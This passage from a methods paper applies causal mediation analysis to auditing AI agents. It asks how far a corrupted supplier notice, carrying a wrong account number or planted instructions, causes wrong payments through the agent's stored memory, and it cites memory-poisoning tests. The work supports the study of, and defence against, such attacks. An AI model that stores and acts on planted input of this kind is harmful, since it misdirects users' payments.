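$E[Y(a, M(a'))] = \sum_x \sum_m E[Y \mid A=a, M=m, X=x] \, P(M=m \mid A=a', X=x) \, P(X=x)$

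To estimate the rate of wrong payments for a corrupted notice with clean memory, the auditor first finds the rate for each state of memory in sessions with the corrupted notice. The auditor then averages these rates, weighting each by how often that state occurs after a clean notice. The auditor does this separately for each background and averages the results over all backgrounds.

The proof replaces unobservable quantities with logged ones, a step at a time:

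1. Write the mixed case as an average of $E[Y(a,m) \mid M(a')=m, X=x]$ over the memory states that input $a'$ would produce.
2. Drop $M(a')=m$ from the condition, which cross-world independence allows.
3. Add $A=a$ to the condition, because input and action have no unrecorded common cause, and then $M=m$, because memory and action have none either.
4. Replace $Y(a,m)$ with the logged $Y$, by consistency.
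5. Replace the probability of $M(a')=m$ with the logged frequency of $M=m$ after input $a'$, because input and memory have no unrecorded common cause.

Positivity guarantees that the averages in these steps exist.

The payment-heavy sessions show how an incomplete $X$ distorts the estimate. Suppose that after a clean notice the agent never stores the wrong number and pays a wrong account in 2% of sessions. After the corrupted notice it pays a wrong account in 25% of sessions, so the total effect is 23 percentage points. If $X$ includes the workload, the formula puts the rate in the mixed case at half of 40% plus half of 10%, or 25%. Restoring clean memory doesn't change the rate, so the mediated effect is correctly zero. If $X$ leaves the workload out, the formula puts the mixed case at 16%, and memory seems to account for 9 of the 23 points, or 39% of the harm.

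Imai and colleagues reach the same formula from a more compact pair of conditions, which they call *sequential ignorability*. With $a$ and $a'$ either equal or different, and positivity assumed as before, the conditions are:

$\{Y(a', m), M(a)\} \perp A \mid X$

$Y(a', m) \perp M(a) \mid A = a, X$

In words, the input must be as good as random given the background, and memory must be as good as random given the background and the input. Imai and colleagues consider this version easier to judge than Pearl's, and the two versions are equivalent when an experimenter randomises the input. The second line includes cross-world independence because $a'$ may differ from $a$, so the simpler wording does not weaken the assumption. Everything in $X$ must also predate the input, so the analysis cannot adjust for something like the supplier's reply.

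Even when all the conditions hold, estimates from a small log are unreliable. In a simulation that satisfied every assumption, Imai and colleagues found that nominal 95% confidence intervals for one mediated effect contained the true value 82% of the time with 50 observations and 92% with 500.

### Randomising the notice does not randomise memory

An operator could improve on ordinary logs by sending test notices and using a coin toss to decide which contain a wrong number. Bookkeeping quality and mailbox type would then be related to the input only by chance. This satisfies both the condition on input and action and the condition on input and memory, so the difference in wrong payments is a sound estimate of the total effect.

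Using a coin toss to decide which sessions follow a corrupted notice does not remove confounding between memory and action, because the agent still chooses what to save. Every session in the payment-heavy table followed a corrupted notice. If a coin toss had selected those sessions, the table would look the same, and the inert note would still appear to add 18 points.

Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment that Nelson, Clawson and Oxley published in 1997. The experimenters randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. They expected the report to change how much students cared about public order, and this to change their tolerance of the Klan. But they could randomise only the report. Conservative students may care more about public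 order and, in some cases, also be more sympathetic to groups like the Klan, so the two attitudes could be linked for reasons unrelated to the report.

An agent's memory is easier to set than a student's attitude, so an operator could randomize the memory state with a second coin toss. This would identify $E[Y(a,m)]$, the average outcome for each combination of notice and memory, and therefore the controlled direct effects, but it would not be enough to identify the natural effects.

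### The dispute over cross-world independence

In the supplier example, cross-world independence means that two facts about a session are unrelated: whether the agent would pay a wrong account if it had the corrupted notice and a given memory, and what memory it would have had after a clean notice. Nobody can observe both in the same session. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists this assumption separately from the usual confounding assumptions and calls it stronger "because no physical experiment can ensure it".

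The cross-world independence assumption can fail even when there are no treatment-induced confounders, though analysts often treat it as another way of ruling them out. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show this with a hypothetical case. Knee surgery improves quality of life partly by helping people walk faster. Suppose a gene damages knee joints and also causes bad surgical scars. The gene slows walking only in people who have no surgery, because it cannot affect an artificial joint, and it causes scars only in people who have surgery. It therefore doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life within either group. But the natural direct effect combines the walking speed people would have without surgery with the quality of life they would have after it, and the gene influences both.

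An agent could have the same problem. Suppose half of the offices use an accounting plug-in with a list of known account numbers. After a clean notice, agents with the plug-in save nothing because the number is already on the list, while agents without it save the correct number. After a corrupted notice, the plug-in doesn't affect what the agent saves, but at payment the plug-in checks the notice in the folder and prevents every wrong payment. Without the plug-in, an agent with the corrupted notice pays a wrong account in 60% of sessions if its memory is empty and in 20% if its memory holds the correct number.

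Now suppose the auditor doesn't know about the plug-in. Among sessions with a corrupted notice, the logs show wrong payments in 30% of those with empty memory and 10% of those with the correct number in memory. These rates are averages, since half of the offices in each group have the plug-in. After clean notices, memory is empty half the time and correct the other half, so the mediation formula gives 20% for the mixed case. The true figure is 10%, because the half of offices with the plug-in would have empty memory and no wrong payments, while the other half would have the correct number and a 20% rate of wrong payments.

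Randomising both notice and memory would confirm the 30% and the 10%. A separate experiment with clean notices would confirm that memory is empty half the time. The error arises only when the auditor combines these correct results. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes cross-world independence as the assumption needed to link two such experiments.

Whether to assume cross-world independence depends on the causal model. In Pearl's model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own random term, and the random terms are all independent of one another. Cross-world independence then follows from the graph. Under an older model by Robins, independence holds only among quantities that could occur together under one setting of the treatment, which is not enough to identify the natural effects.

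Robins and Richardson point out that the two models can make the same predictions for every experiment on the treatment and the mediator but still differ on the natural direct effect. Someone who wrongly adopted Pearl's model could get that effect wrong, and no such experiment would reveal the mistake.

Richardson, Robins and Pearl argued about this publicly in *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations* (2010). Pearl replied that counterfactuals take their meaning from the laws of nature, not from possible experiments. Newton could attribute the tides to the moon without imagining that anyone would move it. Richardson answered that he and Robins accepted counterfactuals but objected to "intrinsically untestable" assumptions that produce definite conclusions, especially in epidemiology and the social sciences, where researchers seldom know enough about the mechanism to justify them.

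This objection is hard to answer for data on people. Robins and Richardson also calculated how much the data can establish without the assumption. In the plug-in example, their method puts the mixed rate between 0% and 40%, a range that includes both the true 10% and the mistaken 20%.

### What changes when the subject is a program

Robins and Richardson also describe an experiment that would settle the matter. The experimenter withholds the treatment, records the mediator, returns the subject to its state before the experiment, gives the treatment, and sets the mediator to the recorded value. This is impossible with people, but an operator can do it with an agent whose state was saved before the notice arrived. In the plug-in example, each office would get the memory from its own clean run, and the rate would be 10%. A later section describes how to copy memory between runs.

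The agent's output still varies between runs, but if the operator uses independent random draws for the session that writes the memory and the session that makes the payment, cross-world independence holds by design, given the saved state. The objection that nobody could ever test the assumption then no longer applies, and the operator can measure the mixed rate without the mediation formula.

The argument requires a complete saved state. The saved state is incomplete if the company hosting the model updates the model between runs, or if the agent consults a live website. Even a complete saved state doesn't guarantee consistency, because the agent might respond differently to an inserted memory than to the same memory it recorded itself.

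An auditor with only logs benefits less. If the two sessions used independent random draws and the notice created no confounder, any cross-world link must come from something that existed before the notice, such as the plug-in. Adjusting for the complete earlier state would remove that link. But a complete state almost never occurs twice, so the auditor would have only one session for each state, and positivity would fail. The auditor therefore has to choose which parts of the state to adjust for, and can't tell from the logs alone whether that choice was right.

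In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) propose that a "susceptibility marker" would be enough for a yes-or-no mediator. This is a characteristic, present from the start, that determines what the mediator would be under one of the two treatments. With such a marker, the mixed case becomes an average of ordinary controlled outcomes. They don't claim that suitable markers exist in most settings. The plug-in in the example above plays a similar role, because an auditor who knows which offices have it also knows what memory a clean notice would have left.

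The table compares what an operator gains by keeping logs, by also randomising the notice, and by replaying the agent from a saved state while controlling both the notice and the memory.

| Assumption | Logging | Randomising the input | Replay from a saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding of input and action | Only if the logs record every common cause | Yes | Yes |
| No confounding of input and memory | Only if the logs record every common cause | Yes | Yes |
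| No confounding of memory and action | Only if the logs record every common cause | No | Yes |
| No treatment-induced confounder | No, even if the logs record it | No | Not needed, because the operator runs the mixed case directly |
| Cross-world independence | Only if the logs record everything that links the two cases | No | Yes, with independent random draws and a complete saved state |
| Consistency | No, though keeping the full text of memory helps | No | No, because an inserted memory may act differently |
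| Positivity of the input | No, but the auditor can check it | Yes | Yes |
| Positivity of memory | No, but the auditor can check it | No | Yes, for any state the operator can insert |

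## When corruption also changes later questions, notes and tool use

A wrong account number can change the agent's notes as well as its memory. Suppose the agent keeps a scratch note in the project folder while it reads the supplier's notice. If the number looks odd, the agent is more likely to add a warning to the note. At the end of the session, it uses the note to decide what to store in memory, and three weeks later it may open the note again while preparing the payment. The note can therefore affect the payment both through memory and directly.

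A user's follow-up question can do the same. Someone who reads the agent's account of the notice may ask whether the supplier has changed banks. The question gives the agent a reason to store a warning and the user a reason to check the number before requesting the payment. Similarly, if the unusual number leads the agent to search the mailbox for old invoices, the results can shape its memory and also lead it to save a draft payment.

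A later question, note or tool call that the corruption changes is a treatment-induced confounder, $L$. *Non-parametric efficient causal mediation with intermediate confounders* (Díaz, Hejazi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four paths from treatment to outcome in a graph with such a variable. One is direct, one passes only through the mediator $M$ (here, memory), one passes only through $L$, and one passes through $L$ and then $M$. The natural indirect effect covers both paths through memory.

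### Two versions of one scratch note

The natural effects depend on the mixed case $Y(1, M(0))$, which becomes $Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0)))$ when the scratch note $L$ is included. As with the supplier's reply in the earlier example, the payment depends on $L(1)$ and the clean memory on $L(0)$, and no logged session contains both. The rate of wrong payments in the mixed case therefore depends on which values of $L(1)$ and $L(0)$ occur together.

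Leaving out the background $X$, the average is

$E[Y(1,M(0))] = \sum_{l,l'} \sum_m E[Y \mid A=1, L=l, M=m] \, P(M=m \mid A=0, L=l') \, P(L(1)=l, L(0)=l')$

Logs can supply the first two factors but not the last. They show how often each scratch note follows each notice, but not which pair of notes the same run would produce under the two notices. Rudolph and Díaz (2022) explain in *Efficient and flexible estimation of natural mediation effects under intermediate confounding* that the two versions are correlated because they share unmeasured causes. For an agent, one such cause could be a system prompt that encourages caution.

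An example with invented numbers shows how much the pairing matters. The scratch note contains a warning in 50% of sessions after a corrupted notice and in 20% after a clean one. After a clean notice, memory contains a warning exactly when the scratch note does. After a corrupted notice, memory contains a warning in 80% of sessions where the scratch note has one and in 20% of sessions where it doesn't. An agent with the corrupted notice pays a wrong account 10% of the time if the scratch note or memory contains a warning, and 90% of the time if neither does. With a clean notice, the rate is 2% whether or not there is a warning.

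After a corrupted notice, 40% of sessions have no warning anywhere, so the overall rate of wrong payments is 42% and the total effect is 40 percentage points. The effect through memory is 42% minus the rate in the mixed case:

| How the two scratch notes pair up | Mixed runs with no warning | Wrong payments in the mixed case | Effect through memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run would have a warning after both notices | 30% | 34% | +8 points |
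| The two notes are unrelated | 40% | 42% | 0 |
| Every run with a warning after the clean notice would also have one after the corrupted notice | 50% | 50% | −8 points |

All three rows produce identical logs, and identical results in any experiment that sets the notice, the scratch note and the memory to chosen values. So even an auditor who has recorded every scratch note can't tell whether the notice, acting through memory, caused harm, prevented it or did neither. Without replay, the auditor has to change the question or add an assumption.

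In 2005, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called a variable like $L$ a *recanting witness*, because it has to respond to the treatment along one path and take that response back along another. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) sets out their criterion, which here is that the notice affects the scratch note, and the scratch note affects the payment both through memory and by another route. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* expresses the same restriction in terms of arrows. Each arrow leaving the treatment can carry only one version of the treatment, but the mixed case requires the arrow from the notice to the scratch note to carry both.

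### Effects that keep each arrow to one version

A *path-specific effect* is the part of an effect that travels along chosen paths. Logs can identify it if the choice respects the rule about arrows. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, give the formula

$E[Y(a_3, L(a_1), M(a_2, L(a_1)))] = \sum_{x,l,m} E[Y \mid a_3,l,m,x] \, P(m \mid a_2,l,x) \, P(l \mid a_1,x) \, P(x)$

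Here $a_1$ is the version of the notice that reaches the scratch note, $a_2$ the version that reaches memory directly, and $a_3$ the version that reaches the payment directly. Memory and payment now depend on the same scratch note, $L(a_1)$, so the unknown pairing drops out. Starting with everything clean and corrupting one arrow at a time gives:

| Arrow that becomes corrupted | Wrong payments | Effect |
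|---|---|---|
| Notice to payment | 2% → 74% | +72 points |
| Notice to scratch note | 74% → 50% | −24 points |
| Notice to memory | 50% → 42% | −8 points |

The corrupted notice would cause far more wrong payments if it didn't also prompt warnings. The last row shows how much the notice changes the agent's memory directly, rather than through the scratch note. But the −24 points combine the scratch note's direct effect on the payment with its effect through memory, and these effects cannot be separated using the logs. The analysis therefore cannot answer the original question of how much of the notice's effect passed through memory in total.

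The formula still relies on cross-world independence, but not on the impossible pairing. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that when there is no recanting witness, a path-specific effect equals the effect of intervening on an expanded graph, where each arrow has its own copy of the treatment. An operator could try to build that graph by giving one version of the notice to the component that writes memory and another to the component that pays.

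A simpler solution is to treat the scratch note and memory as one *joint mediator*. Zhou and Wodtke give the corresponding formula:

$E[Y(a, L(a'), M(a'))] = \sum_{x,l,m} E[Y \mid a,l,m,x] \, P(l,m \mid a',x) \, P(x)$

In the example, the direct effect is again +72 points and the joint indirect effect is −32 points. The joint effect shows whether the agent's notes of either kind mattered, provided that no further variable, such as the user's question, confounds the pair. It doesn't show which of the two the operator should repair. Restoring clean versions of both notes while leaving the wrong notice in the folder would raise the rate of wrong payments from 42% to 74%, because it would remove the warnings.

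### Drawing memory from a distribution

*Interventional effects* avoid the pairing in a different way. They replace each run's own memory with $G(a)$, a random draw from the memories that notice $a$ leaves in runs with the same background. Díaz and colleagues and Zhou and Wodtke both give the formula, which in the notation used here is

$E[Y(a, G(a'))] = \sum_{x,l,m} E[Y \mid a,l,m,x] \, P(l \mid a,x) \, P(m \mid a',x) \, P(x)$

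The probability of each memory no longer depends on the scratch note, so the formula needs no cross-world assumption, though the logs must still include every common cause of memory and payment. The interventional indirect effect is $E[Y(1,G(1))] - E[Y(1,G(0))]$. It measures how much the rate of wrong payments would change in a fleet of agents that all had the corrupted notice if the mix of memories shifted from what clean notices leave to what corrupted notices leave, regardless of which agent gets which memory.

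In the example, a random memory contains a warning 50% of the time after corrupted notices and 20% of the time after clean ones. The rates of wrong payments with these memories are 30% and 42% respectively, so the interventional indirect effect is −12 points. That is outside the range of possible natural effects, −8 to +8 points. An agent's own memory often repeats a warning already in its scratch note, whereas a random draw gives more of those warnings to runs that have no other warning.

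The interventional effects also don't add up to the ordinary total effect. The direct effect of 40 points and the indirect effect of −12 give an overall effect of 28, but the notice raised wrong payments by 40 points.

### Miles's objection

Miles (2022) argues in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that any measure of mediation should be zero when nobody has a mediated effect. Interventional effects do not meet this *sharp null criterion*.

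Suppose half of a company's agents store the account number from the notice but always pay from a locked supplier register, so their memory doesn't affect the payment. The other half pay from memory but never store bank details from notices, so the notice doesn't change the details they remember. The notice therefore doesn't cause any wrong payments by changing an agent's memory.

After a corrupted notice, half of all memories contain the wrong number. Random draws give that number to half of the agents that pay from memory, so 25% of all agents pay a wrong account. Draws from the memories left by clean notices cause no wrong payments. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.25, although no individual run has a mediated effect. If the auditor had recorded each agent's type before the notice arrived, each agent would receive a memory drawn from its own type, and the interventional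 indirect effect would be zero.

In Miles's proof, the treatment-induced confounder separates the two types only after treatment, so the analyst can't include it among the background variables. The effect can come arbitrarily close to 0.25, but positivity prevents it from reaching that value. Drawing the mediator from cases with the same confounder value doesn't solve the problem, since that version of the effect can approach 0.5 in the same construction.

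The interventional effect can also have the wrong sign, even when some runs do have a mediated effect. An invented example, based on another of Miles's constructions, shows how. In 10% of runs, the notice puts the wrong number into memory and the agent pays it. In 50%, the notice leads the agent to delete an old wrong number, but the agent pays from the register anyway. In the remaining 40%, the agent pays from memory, but the notice doesn't change memory. The notice reduces the share of bad memories by 40 points, and memory determines the payment in half of the runs, so the interventional effect is −0.20, while the true mediated effect is +0.10.

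VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had already argued in 2017 that such cases would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to treatment would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that ruling this out requires a further assumption, and that the direction of the effect remains unreliable even with that assumption.

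The defenders also argue that researchers aren't always asking about mediation. In research on racial disparities, for example, nobody can assign race, and a policymaker may want to know what would happen if one group had another group's distribution of some mediator. Miles accepts this use and objects only when researchers treat the result as evidence of a mechanism.

A complete split between types is probably rare among agents, but a partial one is easy to find. In the OpenClaw tests by Dash and colleagues, instructions conditional on an affirmative reply entered memory more often than direct commands did, but changed behaviour less often once stored. Multiplying the two rates within each type and then averaging the products gives 8.7%, while averaging each rate across types before multiplying, which is roughly what a random draw does, gives 12.5%.

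The error would be in the opposite direction for the models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, because storing planted text and acting on it tended to occur together. An auditor should therefore record the model, the agent's design and the type of input, and draw memories only from comparable runs.

Miles left open whether any useful measure could meet the criterion when treatment-induced confounders exist. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) answered with measures that are zero when no mechanism operates through the path in question. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, examine a version that replaces the recanting witness on one route with a "twin", $T(a)$, drawn at random from the distribution of $L(a)$. For the path from the notice through the scratch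 note to memory and then to the payment, the effect is

$E[Y(1, T(1), M(0, L(1)))] - E[Y(1, T(1), M(0, L(0)))]$

The total effect is the sum of the four path effects and a fifth term, which reflects the treatment-induced confounding. But a recanting-twin effect can differ greatly from the natural effect along the same path. In the scratch-note example, if the two notes are unrelated, the natural effect is +8 points and the recanting-twin effect is −12.

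Le and colleagues showed that the two kinds of effect are equal in a linear model where $L$ and the mediator don't interact. They then simulated 320 non-linear settings in four scenarios. The two kinds of effect differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases and gave a different ranking of paths in 15% to 56%. How much they differed depended heavily on the correlation between $L(0)$ and $L(1)$, which can't be determined from logs.

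### Assuming a direction

An auditor who wants the natural effects can sometimes recover them by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that the treatment never pushes $L$ in the opposite direction. Here, any run with a warning in the scratch note after the clean notice would also have one after the corrupted notice. That assumption fixes the pairing. Write $p_a$ for the probability of a warning after notice $a$, and

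$R(l,l') = \sum_m E[Y \mid A=1,L=l,M=m] \, P(M=m \mid A=0,L=l')$

Leaving out the background again, the formula that Rudolph and Díaz use becomes

$E[Y(1,M(0))] = p_0 R(1,1) + (p_1-p_0) R(1,0) + (1-p_1) R(0,0)$

The three terms cover runs with a warning after either notice, runs with a warning only after the corrupted notice, and runs with no warning. In the example they are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.45, which add up to a rate of 50% in the mixed case, and the effect through memory is −8 points. This answers the original question, but only for one or more yes-or-no confounders and if the assumption is true.

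Rudolph and Díaz consider monotonicity reasonable in trials that offer people a treatment they can refuse. In their application, the treatment is a housing voucher, and a family is unlikely to use a voucher only if it isn't offered one. The assumption is less convincing for an agent because its output varies between runs. The agent could, by chance, include a warning after the clean notice and omit it after the corrupted one.

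If that randomness were the only source of variation and every run started from the same state, the two scratch notes would be unrelated. The mixed rate would then be 42%, the same value the interventional formula gives for $E[Y(1,G(0))]$. But agents in different offices start from different states, so an auditor would have to record whatever makes some of them more cautious than others.

Another assumption is that the scratch note and memory don't interact in their average effect on the payment. Miles shows that the natural and interventional indirect effects are then equal, and that logs identify both. The assumption fails in this example because a warning in either place makes the other redundant.

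### When nobody kept the scratch note

All the formulas above require a record of $L$, but an agent may delete its working files when a task ends. *Proximal* methods use two recorded variables, $Z$ and $W$, as imperfect stand-ins for the missing $L$. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (Zhang, Shan and Li, 2026) applies these methods to interventional effects.

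For the scratch note, $Z$ could be whether the agent ran extra mailbox searches, and $W$ whether the user opened the working file before the agent deleted it. Given the notice, the scratch note and the background, $W$ must be unrelated to both memory and $Z$. Once memory is held equal too, $Z$ must be unrelated to the payment. Each stand-in also needs at least as many categories as the missing variable, and must vary enough with it. The analyst then looks for a *bridge function* $h$ that satisfies

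$E[Y \mid Z, A=1, M, X] = E[h(W,M,X) \mid Z, A=1, M, X]$

and uses it to calculate

$E[Y(1,G(0))] = \sum_{x,w,m} h(w,m,x) \, P(w \mid A=1,x) \, P(m \mid A=0,x) \, P(x)$

Suppose users open 80% of the files that contain a warning and 20% of the others. For memories without a warning, $h$ is then −17% if the user opened the file and 117% if not. These values fall outside the range of possible rates of wrong payments because $h$ corrects for the noise in $W$. They average 10% over files with a warning and 90% over the others, which are the correct rates. The final answer is 42%, the same as with the scratch note on record. An auditor who treated opening the file as the warning itself would get 56%.

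Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, instead estimate the path-specific effect $A \to M \to Y$. They use two bridge functions, one built on the other:

$E[Y \mid Z,M,A=0,X] = E[h_0(W,M,X) \mid Z,M,A=0,X]$

$E[h_0(W,M,X) \mid Z,A=1,X] = E[h_1(W,X) \mid Z,A=1,X]$

The average of $h_1(W,X)$, weighted by $P(w \mid A=0,x)P(x)$, is the rate of wrong payments when the corrupted notice reaches memory directly but everything else responds to a clean one. The conditions on $W$ are stricter in one respect than those of Zhang and colleagues, because the notice may affect $W$ only through the missing variable, while they also allow a direct effect.

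Zhang and colleagues object that path-specific effects are hard to interpret when the confounder is abstract and unmeasured, because the definition refers to the values it would have taken. The objection is fair if the auditor can describe $L$ only as "something in the session", but weaker if $L$ is a file that the agent is known to have deleted. Both methods work without a record of the missing variable, but they require conditions on the stand-ins that involve that variable, so the auditor cannot fully test them from the logs.

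### Memory rewritten after every session

The supplier example has so far had one scratch note and one memory state. An agent that works for months produces a sequence $L_1, M_1, L_2, M_2, \ldots$, where $L_t$ contains the questions, scratch notes and tool results of session $t$, and $M_t$ is the memory afterwards. If every variable can affect every later one, a corrupted notice in the first session can affect a payment after $T$ sessions through $4^T$ paths, which means 4 paths after one session, 64 after three and more than a million after ten.

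Earlier memory states also become recanting witnesses. Suppose the mediator is $M_{10}$, the memory just before the payment. The memory after session 2 affects $M_{10}$ through later rewrites, but it may also have led the agent to edit a payment template in session 3. If so, it affects the payment both through $M_{10}$ and through the template.

Ou, He and Nabi (2026), in *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, extend the path-specific formula to such sequences, including cases where the treatment occurs more than once, as when the agent reads the notice again in a later session. In the notation used here, with $H$ for everything recorded earlier apart from the notices, the average outcome is

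$\sum E[Y \mid a_Y, H] \, \prod_t P(l_t \mid a_{L_t}, H) \, P(m_t \mid a_{M_t}, H) \, P(x)$

where the sum runs over all histories, and each $a$ is the set of notice versions assigned to that variable. The rule about arrows still applies. Logs can therefore support an estimate of how much of the effect left the notice through the first write to memory, wherever it went next. They cannot generally support an estimate of how much passed through the memory of session 5.

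Interventional effects can cover the whole sequence by drawing a complete memory history at random. Gilbert, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and estimation of mediational effects of longitudinal modified treatment policies*, developed a method for this to study whether mechanical ventilation harmed COVID-19 patients through kidney injury. For a notice that is either clean or corrupted throughout, it gives

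$E[Y(1, \bar{G}(0))] = \sum_{\bar m} E[Y(1,\bar m)] \, P(\bar M(0)=\bar m)$

where $\bar m$ is a complete history of memory states and $\bar{G}(0)$ is a history drawn from those that follow the clean notice. The method estimates each part by working backwards from the last session, and it lets every variable depend on the whole past. In return, it requires a finite set of memory states, each of which must be possible after every earlier history. Even with only three states (no number, the right number and the wrong number), ten sessions have 59,049 possible histories. Few auditors will have enough logs for that, and the results remain open to Miles's objection.

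A *first-order Markov assumption* makes the problem much smaller. It says that the next session depends on the past only through the latest memory state. The rate of wrong payments is then

$E[Y \mid A=a] = \sum_{m_1,\ldots,m_T} P(m_1 \mid a) \, \left[\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(m_t \mid m_{t-1})\right] E[Y \mid m_T]$

With three memory states, the auditor needs to estimate only a three-by-three table of transitions, or one such table per session if the rates change. The number of paths falls from $4^T$ to $2^T$, and every path passes through the memory at each session. No recanting witness remains, because earlier sessions can affect later ones only through the latest memory.

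The assumption therefore also sets the direct effect to zero before the analysis starts. It can hold by design if $M_t$ is the full text of the store, the user's requests follow a fixed script, and the experimenter resets everything else between sessions. It fails in an ordinary office, where the notice stays in the folder, the user remembers the wrong number, and edited files remain edited. It also fails if memory is reduced to a label such as "wrong number retrieved", because the label omits entries that can sit unused for several sessions and then match a request.

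The resulting error can be large. Suppose half of the offices leave the notice in the folder, so the wrong number survives every memory rewrite. In the other half, it survives each rewrite with 60% probability, and once lost it never returns. The average survival rate at the first rewrite is 80%. A Markov model with that rate predicts that 11% of agents will still have the wrong number after ten rewrites, but the true figure is 50%.

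In the logs, the survival rate among agents that still have the wrong number would rise from 80% at the first rewrite to 85% at the second and 89% at the third, because more of the offices that can lose the number would have already lost it. A Markov process whose rates change over time could produce the same rise, so the auditor would also have to check whether the surviving cases come mostly from offices that kept the notice.

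## Sending clean and corrupted inputs down separate routes

An operator who can run the agent again can create the mixed cases directly, instead of inferring them from logs, by giving one part of the agent the notice with the wrong account number and the rest the correct notice. This approach builds on a 2010 proposal by Robins and Richardson to split a treatment into components that act through different routes. Statisticians now call the effects of these components *separable effects*.

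### A cigarette without nicotine

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* explains the idea with a trial that helps people stop smoking. Smoking causes heart attacks, partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and everything else in the smoke harms it only in other ways. Let $N$ be exposure to nicotine and $O$ exposure to the rest. Smokers in the trial get both and quitters get neither, so $N$ and $O$ are always equal, but a nicotine-free cigarette would expose a smoker to $O$ without $N$.

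The heart attack rate among people who smoked such cigarettes would be $E[Y(n=0, o=1)]$. Under the two assumptions, this equals the mixed case $E[Y(1, M(0))]$, in which people smoke but have the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. Measuring this rate requires making the cigarettes and running a trial, but it doesn't require setting anyone's blood pressure or observing the same person both smoking and not smoking.

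For an agent, $N$ is the version of the notice that the memory writer reads, and $O$ is the version that reaches everything else. Adapted from *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025), the definitions are

$SIE = E[Y(n=1, o=1)] - E[Y(n=0, o=1)]$

$SDE = E[Y(n=0, o=1)] - E[Y(n=0, o=0)]$

The separable indirect effect ($SIE$) and the separable direct effect ($SDE$) add up to the total effect. In the supplier example, they would be 0.43 and 0.10, the same as when the notice changes first. Miles notes that an indirect effect defined this way can again meet the sharp null criterion, which interventional effects fail.

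Logs contain only the two cases where $n = o$. They can still identify the mixed case if two conditions hold:

$P(M(n=0,o=1)=m) = P(M(n=0,o=0)=m)$

$P(Y(n=0,o=1)=y \mid M(n=0,o=1)=m) = P(Y(n=1,o=1)=y \mid M(n=1,o=1)=m)$

Under the first condition, the version given to the rest of the agent does not change how often each memory occurs. Under the second, once we know the memory, the version the writer read gives no further information about the payment. If both hold, the mediation formula gives the mixed rate. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) calls this kind of requirement the dismissible components condition, and warns that treatment-induced confounding or an unmeasured common cause of mediator and outcome can break it. The original data cannot verify the condition, but a later trial that varies the components independently could test it.

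Such a trial also makes the condition unnecessary. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) points out that with four randomised arms, full adherence and no dropouts, the separable effects are identified by design. In medicine, a four-arm trial usually has to wait until someone develops a treatment that separates the components, such as a nicotine-free cigarette, but an operator with a copy of the agent can run one right away.

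Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, generalise the split to *edge interventions*, which give each arrow leaving a cause its own value. They advise using edge interventions only where someone could at least conceive of assigning the component of the cause that affects one consequence and not the others. They also remark that one might be able to construct the responses to conflicting treatments for logic gates in a digital circuit. An agent restored from a saved state is more like such a circuit than a patient is.

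### Splitting the notice or copying the memory

There are two ways to run the mixed case. If a separate program writes the memory, the operator can give that program one version of the notice and the rest of the agent the other. Often there is no separate program, as in Leong's experiments, where the model that read the document also decided when to call the save tool. In such cases, the operator can do a full run of the agent with each version and copy the memory store from one run into the other.

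The two procedures give the same rate of wrong payments if the writer's memory depends only on its own version of the notice, and if that version affects the payment only through memory. The scratch-note example violates the first condition because the writer receives the clean notice but reads a scratch note that the agent wrote from the corrupted one. Wrong payments then occur in 50% of runs, and the effect through memory is −8 points. If the operator instead copies the whole memory from a clean run, the rate is 42% and the effect is zero, provided that all runs start from the same state and use independent random draws.

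Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. Splitting isolates what the writer takes directly from the notice. Copying measures the whole route, because it also brings over whatever the clean scratch note contributed to memory. Andrews and Didelez make the corresponding point about medicine, where separable effects no longer reflect mediation through the mediator alone if the treatment changes a confounder of that mediator and the outcome.

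Violations of the second requirement are easy to miss. For example, a memory writer might also add a payment reminder to the calendar. The wrong number would then reach the payment without passing through the store, and copying only the store would omit the reminder.

The two procedures can also give different results because they act at different times. If the operator splits the notice only in the first session, the agent may find the corrupted version in the folder a week later and save a new note. Copying in the clean memory just before the payment would overwrite that note. The two procedures then agree only if nothing writes to memory between the split and the payment, or if the operator also keeps the two versions apart in every later session.

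Researchers have already copied memory between runs in other settings. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained a small model to keep notes in files because its context was periodically cleared. The researchers forked each run just after the first clearing and kept everything but the notes fixed. Replacing the notes with notes of similar length from another task of the same kind cut the success rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points, and blanking them cut it by 14.1. The agent was clearly using its notes, but notes from another task differ from the right ones in almost every respect, so these results don't measure how much of a particular error the notes would carry.

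*SReWAM* (2026) ran a similar experiment on a robot controller whose memory consists of numerical weights. Each trial started runs from the same simulator state with the robot's own memory, an empty memory and a memory from another episode of the same task. The researchers checked the method with runs that left the history unchanged, and excluded 29 episodes because the replayed camera images didn't match the originals. On one group of tasks, the robot succeeded 83.16% of the time with its own memory and 83.15% and 82.76% with the two substitutes. It did best with its own memory in all four groups, but the margin in this group is too small to show that the memory's content mattered.

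### The four runs, step by step

For the supplier example, the procedure could go as follows:

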